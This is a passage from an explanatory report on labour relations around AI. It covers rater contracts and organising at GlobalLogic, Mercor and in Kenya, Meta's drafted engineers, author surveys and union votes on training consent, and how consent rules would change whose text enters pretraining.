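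Unions and employers can easily disagree over whether AI counts as technological change, which the Code defines as equipment or material "of a different nature or kind" from what the employer used before, together with a related change in how people work. A bank that replaces call-centre staff with a voice agent would struggle to deny that this meets the definition. It could more plausibly argue that an AI feature added to its existing software is an update. Recording staff to train AI might fall outside the definition, because it doesn't change how they work. If a contract contains its own procedure on technology, the statutory one may not apply.

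Ontario, the largest province, has no equivalent rule for the employers it regulates. Unions there depend on their contracts and on arbitrators. For hospital staff and some others who may not strike, an arbitrator decides the terms of a new contract. These arbitrators try to set the terms that free bargaining would have led to, which makes them cautious about new kinds of clause. A union that asks for the first AI clause in its sector must show that it is needed, which is difficult before the technology has done any harm.

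Arbitrators who interpret existing contracts have been more helpful on monitoring. In a 1965 Ontario case involving the KVP paper company, an arbitrator held that a rule an employer imposes on its own must be reasonable and consistent with the contract. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on that approach in 2013, when it upheld a decision against random alcohol tests at Irving's paper mill in New Brunswick. The mill was dangerous, but the company cited only eight alcohol incidents in 15 years, and the majority accepted that this didn't justify the intrusion.

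A union could use the same test against a programme like Meta's even if its contract didn't mention AI. The employer would have to explain why it needed everybody's keystrokes and why volunteers wouldn't be enough. These rulings limit what an employer can impose, but they don't oblige it to negotiate a price. Ontario's own statute on electronic monitoring requires even less. Since 2022, employers with 25 or more employees have had to have a written policy on it, but the law doesn't restrict the monitoring or the use of the data collected.

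### Why employers refuse

Employers have reasonable grounds for resisting some of these clauses. Port employers argued that semi-automated cranes let a terminal move more cargo on the same land, and that one port with these cranes had gained work for dockworkers as traffic grew. Traffic may have grown for other reasons, but a port that can't expand does have to use its space better. Employers also worry that a broad definition of AI would require a meeting for every software update, and that terms would stay fixed for four or six years while the technology changes every few months.

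These objections are stronger against bans on automation than against requiring consent to recording. An employer that needs permission to train on keystrokes can still buy a crane or an AI agent. Meta argued that its models need real examples from capable people, which explains why it wanted the data but would equally have justified offering to pay for it. The company did pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a business built on data from contractors.

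Competition is a better reason, because a call-centre company that gives staff a veto, or a share of the proceeds, will have higher costs than a rival that records everyone for free. Legal tradition also matters. American employers regard technology decisions as management's to make, and they are reluctant to grant something in one contract that another union might then demand.

### Bargaining across a whole industry

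Sector-wide bargaining would deal with the competition problem by setting the same terms for every employer in an industry. The French government routinely extends sector-wide agreements to firms that never signed them. In the United States, unions usually bargain with one employer or workplace at a time. *Clean Slate for Worker Power*, a 2020 project at Harvard Law School, proposed changing the law to allow bargaining by sector. California has tried a partial version for fast food, where a council of employer and worker representatives can raise the minimum wage at large chains.

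A sectoral agreement for call centres might require employers to get workers' consent before recording calls to train a model, and set a fee per hour of recording. No employer in the sector could undercut the others by ignoring these terms. Sectoral agreements could also help workers in industries with few union members, such as technology, where Bansal puts membership at just under 6%.

New Zealand's experience suggests that sector-wide bargaining can be fragile. A 2022 law let a union start sector-wide talks with the support of 1,000 workers or 10% of those covered, but a new government repealed it in December 2023, before any agreement was completed. AI also poses its own difficulty, because the skills an agent needs are common to many industries. A developer that finds recordings expensive in banking can get similar ones from insurance, or from a country without the rule.

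Emily Mazo of Columbia University, who studies collective action by technology workers, suggests putting elected worker representatives on company boards or giving other worker bodies a say in decisions. At a company such as Meta, this would let staff object to a recording programme while managers were still designing it. Worker directors in the minority could be outvoted, but they would still see the programme's privacy review.

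## The bargaining position of hired raters

Raters have given clearer consent to train AI models than the novelists, actors and office staff whose work developers copied or recorded. They know what the job is for, they can turn it down, and a company pays them for it. Their judgements also affect a model's behaviour more directly than a novel or a keystroke does, because post-training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. But somebody else writes their terms and the rating instructions, and no signed agreement appears to give raters a say over those instructions or over what a company does with their ratings.

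### From the developer to the rater

Developers often hire raters through other companies. Google pays GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters in 2025 and found others through staffing agencies. The Nation (2025) reported that agency raters earned about two-thirds as much as GlobalLogic's own staff for judging the same answers, because the agencies took a cut.

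Other developers buy ratings from companies that recruit online. Scale AI runs several platforms, including Outlier and Remotasks. Mercor recruits lawyers and other professionals, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Toloka, another platform, defines a customer as anyone who buys the work "directly or indirectly", so a second company may stand between the rater and the developer.

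When raters are hired through a contractor, it is hard to know whom to bargain with. A union's legal claim is normally against the employer, but the AI developer sets the budget and usually decides what counts as a good answer. For example, GlobalLogic, which employs raters for Google, can't promise to change Google's instructions, and Google can reply that the raters work for GlobalLogic.

US labour law can treat two companies as joint employers if both control the terms of work. In January 2024 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain with YouTube Music contractors employed by Cognizant. Google's contract with Cognizant then expired, and an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2025 because there was nothing left to decide. A developer that can let a contract lapse may therefore never have to bargain, even if the board rules against it.

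### What a rater agrees to

Moonvalley, a Toronto company that makes AI video models, has advertised that it trains them on licensed footage. It asks much less of itself when it deals with the people who label its data. They accept Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* (2025) with a click, and its main terms are as follows:

- The annotator "irrevocably assigns" every label, classification and note to Moonvalley from the moment of creation, and gives up any right to be named as its author.
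- Moonvalley may use the work to train AI models, and the annotator has no rights in any of them. The contract doesn't limit this to a particular model or require Moonvalley to ask again before using the work for something new.
- Before accepting a project, the annotator sees its description and objectives. The contract's list of what the platform displays doesn't mention which model the work will train.
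- The annotation guidelines are trade secrets. Annotators may not share information about them, or even "advise others on data labeling best practices". The general duty of confidentiality lasts for five years after the agreement ends.
- Moonvalley has 30 days to review a piece of work and up to 60 more to pay for it, so an annotator whose work passes first time could still wait three months for the money.

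Amazon Mechanical Turk is a large marketplace for small online tasks. Its *Participation Agreement* makes the work done there a "work made for hire" that belongs to whoever requested it. Since copyright hardly covers a rater's preferences, in practice clauses like this mainly make it harder for a rater to claim anything later.

Raters can stop working but can't take back ratings they have already given. Mercor tells contractors that they may read each agreement in full before signing, decline it, and later close their account and have their personal data deleted. The offer doesn't include removing their judgements from a client's model. Raters have therefore opted in, but their consent is permanent and covers uses they haven't heard of yet.

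Mercor refuses to amend individual clauses in its raters' contracts because the agreement is "standardised for all contractors to ensure fairness and consistency". Uniform contracts prevent Mercor from giving better terms to whoever argues hardest, but they also mean that only a group could get a clause changed.

Mercor's *Terms of service*, an undated set of rules for workers, makes it hard for them to bypass the company and deal directly with clients. Workers may discuss pay only through Mercor's platform, and for two years after leaving they need Mercor's permission to work for any client it introduced. Mercor may also change the terms without prior notice.

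Most platform raters are independent contractors on paper, and anyone who signs up to work through HumanSignal accepts that status as part of the terms. Courts and labour boards look at how the work is done rather than at the label, but until someone challenges it, raters are in the same weak legal position as other freelancers. A lawsuit filed in California in May 2025 accused Surge AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, of misclassifying raters as contractors to avoid paying for all their time. A win for the raters wouldn't settle whether they could unionise, which depends on a separate federal test.

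### Who writes the instructions

The client or the data company normally supplies the rating guide. Each task on Toloka has its own instructions and acceptance criteria. OpenTrain AI's *Terms of Service* classify instructions, datasets and prompts as the client's content.

Suppose a guide tells raters to mark down any answer that takes a side on assisted dying. One rater thinks a chatbot should answer directly when asked for its view. She can apply the guide anyway, skip the task, or follow her own judgement and risk having her work rejected. On Mechanical Turk, a requester doesn't have to pay for work it rejects for good cause. Her opinion will affect the model mainly where the guide leaves room for interpretation.

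A rater who disputes a rejection may have little recourse. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch they had spent about 15 hours over three days comparing pairs of answers from AI models. Outlier then suspended their account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

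Professionals have more influence over content. Mercor's job listing *IP Expert* (May 2026) offered patent lawyers and agents $85 to $120 an hour to invent realistic cases, write reference answers, grade an AI's attempts and give written feedback for the research team to use. A lawyer who writes the reference answer decides much of what the model learns about, for example, how cautiously to advise a client. But the lawyer grades against a "structured rubric" and attends calibration sessions, which are normally meant to make graders score alike. The lawyer could use the feedback to object to the rubric, but the listing doesn't oblige anyone to change it.

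These professionals can also go back to their usual work if they dislike the terms, so each has some bargaining power. This helps them less once they have started, since Mercor's *Intellectual Property Expert*, a similar listing, warns that projects may end early. Contractors and others filed at least seven class actions against Mercor within weeks of a data breach, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The breach allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. One suit also accuses the company of monitoring contractors' machines and sharing the results with clients. These complaints concern the raters' own data, not what the models learn from their work.

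### GlobalLogic and the Alphabet Workers Union

The best-documented attempt by hired raters to organise in the United States was at GlobalLogic. The firm had long supplied "generalist raters" for Google's search engine, and in 2023 it added "super raters", many with advanced degrees, to judge and rewrite the answers of Google's AI products. Some raters joined the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU), which recruits both Google's own staff and its contractors but mostly operates without formal recognition, so companies don't have to bargain with it.

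In February 2025 a super-rater team leader named Levario circulated an AWU survey about pay, benefits and working conditions. GlobalLogic introduced a policy on the use of its internal "social spaces" the same month. The union filed a complaint alleging that the company was illegally silencing workers, according to Fortune (2025). The 1935 Act generally protects employees who discuss pay, even if they have no union.

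More than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August, equal to about a seventh of GlobalLogic's rater workforce that spring. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that workers saw the dismissals as part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. At least two of the workers complained to the labour board, according to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*. A complaint starts an investigation but doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

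GlobalLogic may also have expected to need fewer people. Particle.news cites internal documents, seen by Wired, that point to efforts to automate rating with data from the human raters. If so, the raters had helped train their own replacement, and terms like Moonvalley's would have given them no right to object. A union could ask for a clause that forbids this use or sets a price for it, much as the actors' union did with advertisers. It would need to ask early, because the raters lose most of their bargaining power once the company has enough ratings to replace them.

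Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and so were responsible for their working conditions. The raters ended the year without a contract.

### Data workers in Kenya

Kenya is a centre for outsourced data work, and workers there have formed two separate organisations. Moderators for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok formed a union in May 2023, according to *Kenya* (Madung, 2023), a report in a national newspaper. About 150 people attended the founding meeting in Nairobi. Most moderators are not raters in the sense used here, because their job is to decide which posts a social network should remove. But companies also train filtering systems on those decisions, and the same outsourcing firms often do both moderation and rating.

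Raters and labellers have their own body, the Data Labelers Association (DLA), which ten workers began as an informal collective at the end of 2023. They wanted a trade union but found that too difficult in Kenya, so they set up an association in early 2025, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. As an association, the DLA has no right to recognition under Kenyan law, which reserves that right for registered unions that have signed up a majority of an employer's eligible staff. People who find work through foreign platforms may have no Kenyan employer.

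The DLA gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 800 within a few months. One of the founders told WageIndicator that most members keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms. This secrecy must make a stoppage difficult to threaten, since the association can't easily show an employer how many people would take part.

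The association has proposed a code of conduct for companies. The code calls for an employment contract with "equitable pay", freedom to organise, breaks, and psychological support for people who see harmful material (AFP, 2025). In June 2026, the association joined the moderators' union and other groups in calling for an international convention on platform work (The Standard, 2026). A convention would bind only countries that ratify it.

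Kenya's workers have had more success pursuing a technology company through the courts. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that dismissed moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, even though an outsourcing firm had employed them. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes how Meta has since been withdrawing from the country. The main reason for organising across borders is that a company can respond to local pressure by moving the work elsewhere.

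### The moderators' alliance

On 30 April 2025, unions from nine countries launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi. They came from Ghana, Kenya, Turkey, Poland, Colombia, Portugal, Morocco, Tunisia and the Philippines. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, backs the alliance. Its *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions* (2025) lists the alliance's aims as living wages, safe working conditions and union representation.

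The member unions ratified mental health protocols, which UNI presented in May 2025 and was still promoting in March 2026. The need for them is plain from accounts such as one in UN News (2026), in which a young woman said her job required her to review material showing sexual violence against children. The protocols are the unions' own demands, and will bind an employer only if it signs them or a government turns them into law.

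### The engineers Meta drafted

Meta's engineers showed that a company may yield much faster to people it can't easily replace. In March 2026 Meta created a unit called Applied AI Engineering and invited volunteers. Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) reported that in April the unit's head, Maher Saba, told staff that "the transfers aren't optional". Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported that in May Meta moved 7,000 people into several new AI groups, saying that smaller teams would be more productive and the work more rewarding.

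About 6,500 engineers and product managers ended up in Meta's Applied AI unit. *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (The State of AI, 2026) says that they had to join the unit or leave the company. Staff called the transfer "the draft" and the unit "the gulag". Many had to write coding problems that Meta's models couldn't yet solve. Contractors do similar work for data companies at far lower pay. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an employee took over a livestream open to thousands of colleagues to insult an executive. Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, conceded that the company had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the unit.

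By 25 June Meta had backed down, telling the drafted staff in a memo that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help. A spokesperson described this as more flexibility for employees.

The engineers had no union contract, but they could leave. Gergely spoke to seven senior engineers who had resigned and reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta was offering such people share grants of $400,000 to more than $1 million over three years to stay. Even the smallest grant would add about $133,000 a year to existing pay. A full-time rater on $16 an hour, the minimum one company told AFP it requires for data labellers, would earn about $33,000 a year in total.

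Meta's concession let the engineers stop making training data but gave them no control over how Meta used what they had already made. The complaints that reached the press were about dull work, damaged careers and the lack of choice. Gergely had heard of no such grants for less senior engineers, so the money didn't help everyone in the unit.

### What raters have asked for

Pay is the most common demand in these disputes, usually together with job security. Mental health comes next, particularly for moderators and for labellers who see violent or sexual material. Other demands concern secrecy. GlobalLogic's raters wanted to discuss pay without interference, and Paris Peace Forum's *Africa Tech Workers Rising, Kenya* (2025), which describes a UNI organising project, includes protection for whistleblowers. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* describes joint demands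 by Kenyan and German data workers on wages, outsourcing, health and recognition.

Hardly any of this concerns content, meaning what the guide tells raters to reward. One exception was a letter to Congress in May 2023 from Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's AI answers for another contractor, Appen. He warned that raters had too little time to check answers properly and that this could make the chatbot dangerous. His complaint linked content to workload, which a union can bargain over. Appen dismissed him and several colleagues the next month.

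Raters who are worried about next week's rent will put pay first, so their silence about content doesn't prove that they're satisfied with their instructions. Confidentiality rules also make it risky to criticize those instructions. Mercor's guidance on public posts lets contractors describe their experience of its platform and management but forbids them to share examples of completed work or discuss what clients are doing, so a rater who objects to an instruction can't show it publicly.

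American labour law would be a further obstacle even for a recognised union. Exposure to disturbing material, time per task and discipline for disputed ratings are fairly clearly working conditions. Whether a chatbot should take sides on assisted dying looks more like a decision about the product, which the employer could refuse to discuss. The union would do better to ask for terms that affect content indirectly, such as enough time to check facts, or a right to skip a task for reasons of conscience without losing future work. The closest model may be the committee on software tools that Google's help-page writers won from Accenture.

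### The case for uniform instructions

Data companies say raters already have influence. Outlier describes its contributors as people who "guide AI development to reflect human values and judgment". OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights, and that it acts when subcontractors break them. But these are promises between companies, so a rater would probably struggle to enforce them.

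Developers have a good technical reason to give every rater the same instructions. Suppose raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one, and half prefer each. A reward model fitted to those choices with the usual formula gives both answers the same score, so training on those scores favors neither. If the developer instructs raters to prefer gentle answers and 90% comply, the gentle answer's score will be about 2.2 points higher, because 1/(1 + e^−2.2) is roughly 0.9. The developer then gets a clear signal and can predict how the model will behave. It can also change the instructions if the model turns out too timid, which it couldn't do if every rater followed a private standard.

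The same arithmetic shows how much power the guide's author has. In this example, the model can become gentle without any rater changing their mind about blunt answers.

This argument supports having a single guide but doesn't settle who should write it. A developer could show raters a draft, record their objections and publish the reasons for its decisions, and everyone would still apply the same final text. Developers also have a weaker case for secrecy than they used to, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Detailed rating guides might still help a competitor, but a company could show them to an elected committee of raters under the confidentiality terms those raters have already signed.

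Developers have a stronger objection to giving raters a veto, which is that nobody chose raters to represent the public. The 1,400 people at GlobalLogic were hired for their skills and availability. Users who live with a model's answers have at least as good a claim to decide what it should value, and a raters' union would have no particular reason to speak for those users.

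## What workers say they want, and whom their unions represent

Most people who work on AI agree with the public that companies should ask before training on publicly available material, but they are more divided. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) in 2025. They asked whether companies should be able to train on data such as social media posts and YouTube videos "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners.

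Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may see licensing as slow and expensive, and may benefit professionally from building models faster. They found respondents through university email lists, social media and a site where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI, so the 90% figure doesn't describe any country's population. The question didn't mention payment, and someone who objects to training without consent might readily consent if a company asked.

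### How an early yes can harm a worker

For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers recruited through personal contacts and the freelance platform Fiverr. Almost all wanted companies to ask before training on their work. All wanted payment, though many employees thought their salary was enough while they stayed in the job. They disagreed about credit, partly because some didn't want their names attached to whatever a model might produce.

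Several interviewees based their answer on how good the technology was at the time. A software engineer in Canada was fairly comfortable with a company training on his code because the tools were still weak. He said he would be much more reluctant if they could learn enough to "threaten my job prospects elsewhere". Kyi and colleagues conclude that asking for consent only once, at the beginning, may harm workers.

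Suppose an illustrator accepts $300 to let an agency train on her drawings. The model makes rough sketches that an illustrator still has to finish, so it doesn't compete with her. Three years later the agency uses the same drawings to train a much better model, which produces finished book covers. She might never have agreed to that, but the form she signed allows it. She could now be worse off than if nobody had asked her, because the agency can answer any complaint by pointing to her signature.

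A licence that expires, or that covers only one model, would let a worker reconsider. HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year licence, whereas annotators who sign Moonvalley's contract give up their rights permanently. An expiry date can at least stop the developer from using the work to train its next model. Collective agreements also expire, though the 2026 Hollywood ones run for four years.

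Asking workers for consent again helps only if they can refuse. One engineer told Kyi and colleagues that staff "can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". Very few of the study's 20 participants belonged to a union.

### Refusal, payment and opt-in

Authors agree almost unanimously that developers should ask permission before training AI on their work, but they disagree on whether they would give it. The clearest numbers come from four surveys. The Authors Guild, the main US association for authors, ran one, and the British collecting society ALCS published another in *A Brave New World?*. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) surveyed members of the Australian Society of Authors. The most recent results come from British novelists and appear in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely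 to replace their work*.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Main answers on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | More than 2,400 authors | Late 2023 | 96% want both consent and payment; 38% would license their work if they could control its use in outputs, 33% would not, 29% don't know |
| ALCS | 13,574 writers and literary estates | June to August 2024 | 91% want developers to ask them; 81% would join a paid collective scheme; 48% support a training licence |
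| Liang and colleagues | 419 authors and illustrators | November to December 2024 | 79% would refuse for existing work even if paid; 77% for future work |
| University of Cambridge | 258 novelists and 74 agents and publishing staff | February to May 2025 | 86% of all respondents prefer opt-in; 93% of novelists would probably or definitely opt out under an opt-out rule |

In an ALCS questionnaire, 81% of respondents said they would want to be part of a scheme if ALCS could secure compensation for training and individual deals weren't viable. When the same questionnaire asked them whether they would be "happy to support a licence" that permitted training, 48% said yes. Only 17% said no, but 35% weren't sure.

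A writer could consistently answer yes to joining and no to supporting, because someone who dislikes the training may still want a share of the money if developers are going to train on the books anyway. The 48% therefore seems a better measure of consent to training. ALCS put the 81% in its executive summary and the 48% in the tables at the end. ALCS would manage the licence for writers, so it has an interest in showing strong support.

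Control over outputs also affects whether authors would license their work. In the Authors Guild survey, 78% would not license it if the AI company couldn't prevent certain prompts, such as requests to mimic the author, or significant use of the work in outputs. When the Guild asked about a license with that control and extra pay for identifiable use, 33% refused. Developers can fairly easily block prompts that name an author, but they can't easily stop a model from using what it learned from a book.

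Money alone seems to persuade fewer people. Liang and colleagues asked respondents who would accept payment to name their lowest price, and half said they would take less than $1,000 for an existing work. But based on their percentages, this group had only about 67 people, so the figure is a poor guide to what most authors would charge.

The novelists' preference for opt-in makes sense, because authors who mean to opt out can miss a deadline or not know which rights they own. In the Anthropic settlement, owners opted out only about 0.4% of the listed works, although opting out also meant giving up the payment.

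### Why some writers would agree

Academics seem less opposed than people who write for a living. Most scholarly authors don't object to generative AI but want consent, attribution and compensation, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025). In the ALCS survey, 68% of academics were concerned about AI being trained on their work, compared with 82% of scriptwriters. Part of the difference is probably that academics earn a university salary, which a model that writes passable articles doesn't directly threaten.

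*Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2024) explored these reasons through interviews with 33 writers in the United States and Canada. Professionals were the most likely to want payment. Many writers distinguished between companies that could afford to pay and non-profit projects. Some felt ambivalent or positive about training because they wanted others to learn freely from their work. One novelist was pleased to have "had an influence on the way this machine thinks".

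Two of the writers, from racial groups that are under-represented in publishing and in models' outputs, were keen to contribute their work. One said some models needed more diversity. A Black writer in the same study worried instead that a model would blend her work with everyone else's into art without racial context. A union that refused all training on its members' behalf would satisfy her but not the two who wanted to contribute.

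### How self-selection can exaggerate opposition

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, sent a survey about AI to 12,500 members and other authors and received around 800 replies, a response rate of about 6% (Barone, *Society of Authors*). A quarter of the illustrators and a third of the translators who replied said they had lost work to AI, but people who had lost work or felt strongly about AI had more reason to respond.

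Suppose that half of 10,000 authors would refuse to license their work at any price. If 12% of the refusers answer a survey, and only 4% of the others do, the organisers will receive 600 replies from refusers and 200 from everyone else. They will report that 75% of respondents would refuse, although only 50% of all 10,000 authors would.

By the same arithmetic, if only half of all writers thought developers should ask, ALCS could have got its 91% only if those writers were about ten times as likely to reply as the rest, which is hard to believe. If only half of Australian authors would refuse payment, getting the survey's 79% would need a ratio of just under four, which is more plausible. So it's fairly safe to conclude that most authors want developers to ask, but not that four in five would refuse payment.

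Self-selection can also make opposition look weaker than it is. About 43% of the writers who answered the ALCS survey were 65 or older. Only 57% of respondents aged 75 and over were concerned about training, compared with 78% of those aged 45 to 54. If younger writers were less likely to reply, the survey may have underestimated concern among ALCS members.

### What the contract votes measure

Union votes avoid one of these problems because the union knows how many people could have taken part. WGA members approved their 2026 contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). But Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026) reports that the guild has more than 11,000 members, so about 39% of them voted yes (4,282 ÷ 11,000).

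SAG-AFTRA members ratified their 2026 deal with 91.42% voting yes on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. This works out to 17.6% of eligible members voting yes and only 1.7% voting no.

| Vote | Yes, among voters | Turnout | Yes, among eligible members |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA contract, 2023 | About 99% | Roughly three-quarters | Roughly three-quarters |
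| WGA contract, 2026 | 90.38% | About 43% | About 39% |
| SAG-AFTRA film and TV contract, 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% | 29.9% |
| SAG-AFTRA film and TV contract, 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% | 17.6% |
| Equity ballot on refusing scans, 2025 | 99.6% | 75.1% | 74.8% |

The actors who didn't vote in 2026 may have been content with the deal, certain it would pass, or too busy to read it. Many SAG-AFTRA members rarely work under the film and television contract, so the result may hardly have affected them. Others may have disliked the deal but thought voting was pointless. The vote count alone is consistent with support from anywhere between 17.6% and 98.3% of eligible members.

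Many more members voted in 2023, when both unions had just been on strike. Some prominent actors campaigned against SAG-AFTRA's deal because of its AI terms, and 21.67% of voters rejected it (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). That was about 8.3% of all eligible members, five times the share who voted no in 2026. Opponents had shown that they would vote when they were angry enough, so the fall in no votes probably means that fewer members strongly objected, though some may have given up after losing in 2023.

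Members also had to accept or reject the whole contract, including pay and health funding, so a yes vote doesn't mean that a member liked the training clause. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA warned members that the studios might withdraw concessions if they voted no, and that talks probably wouldn't restart immediately.

Equity's ballot on scanning is better evidence about AI because it dealt only with that subject. Equity asked members whether they were "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set" to secure adequate protections, according to Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV*. InPublishing reports that 7,732 members were eligible, so about 5,800 said yes. But they were voting on a bargaining tactic, and the question didn't mention training.

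Neither Hollywood contract vote in 2026 would have met the 50% turnout rule that Britain applied to strike ballots. NHS Employers' *Consultants and SAS doctor ballot outcome* (2026) reports that a group of senior hospital doctors in England voted 90% in favour of industrial action in July 2026 but missed the threshold because turnout was 42%. The comparison is a little unfair, because approving a contract doesn't require anyone to stop work. SAG-AFTRA needs only a majority of those who vote. Even so, low turnout makes it harder for union leaders to claim that most members actively chose the terms.

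### Who belongs to a union

In 2024, about 10% of employees in the United States and about 22% in the United Kingdom belonged to a union. In the US private sector, the share was about 6%. Hollywood is unusual because its guilds cover nearly all the writing and acting on major studio productions. In a 2024 survey of game developers that Kyi and colleagues cite, 57% thought unions were important for their industry, but only 23% said that they belonged to one or that people at work had discussed forming one.

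Many authors instead join a professional association, which cannot bargain for them as a union can. The Authors Guild had 17,500 members by March 2026. It reports gaining a record 3,500 in 2025 (Authors Guild, 2026). Some new members probably joined because of its campaigns on AI, though others may have wanted help with claims against Anthropic.

People qualify to join the Hollywood guilds mainly by working under guild contracts. Those trying to get their first job therefore have little say, even though AI may threaten junior work first. The WGA's western branch has repeatedly reported that women and people of colour get a smaller share of screenwriting jobs than their share of the US population. Its voters are likely to reflect some of that imbalance.

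The surveys of authors give a rough idea of who takes part in professional associations. Of the Australian respondents, three-quarters were women, 94% had a tertiary education and only 10% were under 35. Of the 13,112 writers who answered the ALCS survey, 16 were under 25. The people who replied may differ from the membership as a whole.

### Whose work has no union behind it

Most people whose writing enters pretraining have no union that can bargain over it:

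- Freelancers can join an association or a collective licence, but in the United States they generally can't bargain together over a minimum price. The Authors Guild is lobbying for a law that would make collective licensing easier.
- Hobbyists have neither an employer nor a fee to negotiate. *FicSim* (2025), a paper on a dataset of fan fiction, describes fan writers' dismay at finding some of their stories in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Lawyers for the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own asked the US Copyright Office to support an opt-out. Professional authors' groups usually ask for more, namely opt-in and payment.
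- Dead authors depend on their heirs, who may want something different from what the author would have wanted. Literary estates gave 462 of the 13,574 answers to ALCS. After the copyright expires, not even the heirs can refuse.
- Authors who write in other languages may have a strong union at home, but it is unlikely to have an agreement with an American developer. Researchers also hear less from them. Loakman and Lin offered their survey only in English, and Gero and colleagues interviewed only North Americans.
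- People who post online have written countless reviews, forum answers and comments without thinking of them as work. A website's terms usually let the company license what its users post. Reddit, for example, agreed in 2024 to license its users' posts to Google.

The last group is probably the largest, because developers take so much pretraining text from the open web. A union's success could leave these people worse off. If professional writers win a high fee, a developer may rely more on text from people who can't charge for it.

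Researchers can ask hobbyists directly for consent when a project is small, but a developer that wants billions of web pages can't do the same. For *FicSim*, researchers contacted each fan writer, gave them a consent form, let them withdraw at any time and promised not to train models on the stories.

### The defence of unions as representatives

Unions have a better claim to speak for their members than low turnout suggests. US law requires national unions to elect officers at least every five years, and local unions at least every three. A committee of volunteer members helped negotiate SAG-AFTRA's 2026 deal, and the elected national board approved it before the members voted, according to Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA National Board "Decisively" Approves Tentative Agreement* (2026). Members who dislike a training clause can vote against the contract and later against the leaders who accepted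 it.

A US union also owes a duty of fair representation to everyone in the bargaining unit, including non-members. It may not treat them arbitrarily, discriminate against them or act in bad faith. The Supreme Court developed this duty in 1944, in a case about a railway union that had used its position against Black workers. Courts give unions wide discretion over what to trade away in bargaining, so a screenwriter who sued the WGA for accepting notice instead of a veto would almost certainly lose. The duty doesn't protect anyone outside the unit, such as a fan fiction writer whose stories help to train the same model as WGA members' scripts.

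Expertise is another reason to let a union negotiate. More than a quarter of the Australian respondents said they had little or no understanding of how developers train AI on published works, and 77% of ALCS's respondents didn't know whether anyone had trained AI on theirs. Few of them could judge what a phrase like "non-affiliated third party" leaves out of a licence, but a union can pay lawyers to do that.

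Some of what these organisations ask for would also help people they don't represent. The Authors Guild is campaigning for a law that would make AI companies disclose their training data. If the law required enough detail, a fan writer or a novelist abroad could use the disclosures to find out whether a company had trained on their work.

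## Experiments on refusal: missing text and what a model learns

Some groups of workers are more willing than others to let a company train on their work, and only some have a union to respond on their behalf. A consent rule could therefore change whose text goes into pretraining. This will affect a model's values only if refusals keep the text out and the model turns out differently without it. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly in separate projects unrelated to unions.

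### How consent rates change a group's share

The share of the training text that comes from one group, g, is:

share of g = (N_g × c_g) ÷ (N_1 × c_1 + N_2 × c_2 + …)

N is the number of works a group has made, and c is its consent rate, the fraction of those works that stay available. The denominator sums N × c over all groups. Under opt-in, c is the fraction of works whose makers agree, and under opt-out, it is one minus the fraction whose makers object.

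Suppose there are 100,000 works, half by group A and half by group B.

| Rule | Works left from A | Works left from B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent needed | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Opt-in; 20% of A and 40% of B agree | 10,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Opt-out; 10% of A and 5% of B object | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| A union covering 80% of A and 30% of B refuses, and everyone else stays in | 10,000 | 35,000 | 22% |

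The opt-in and opt-out rows could easily describe the same people. Most do nothing under either rule, so their work is excluded under opt-in and included under opt-out. Group A is the more reluctant group in both cases, but its share falls by a third under opt-in and hardly at all under opt-out.

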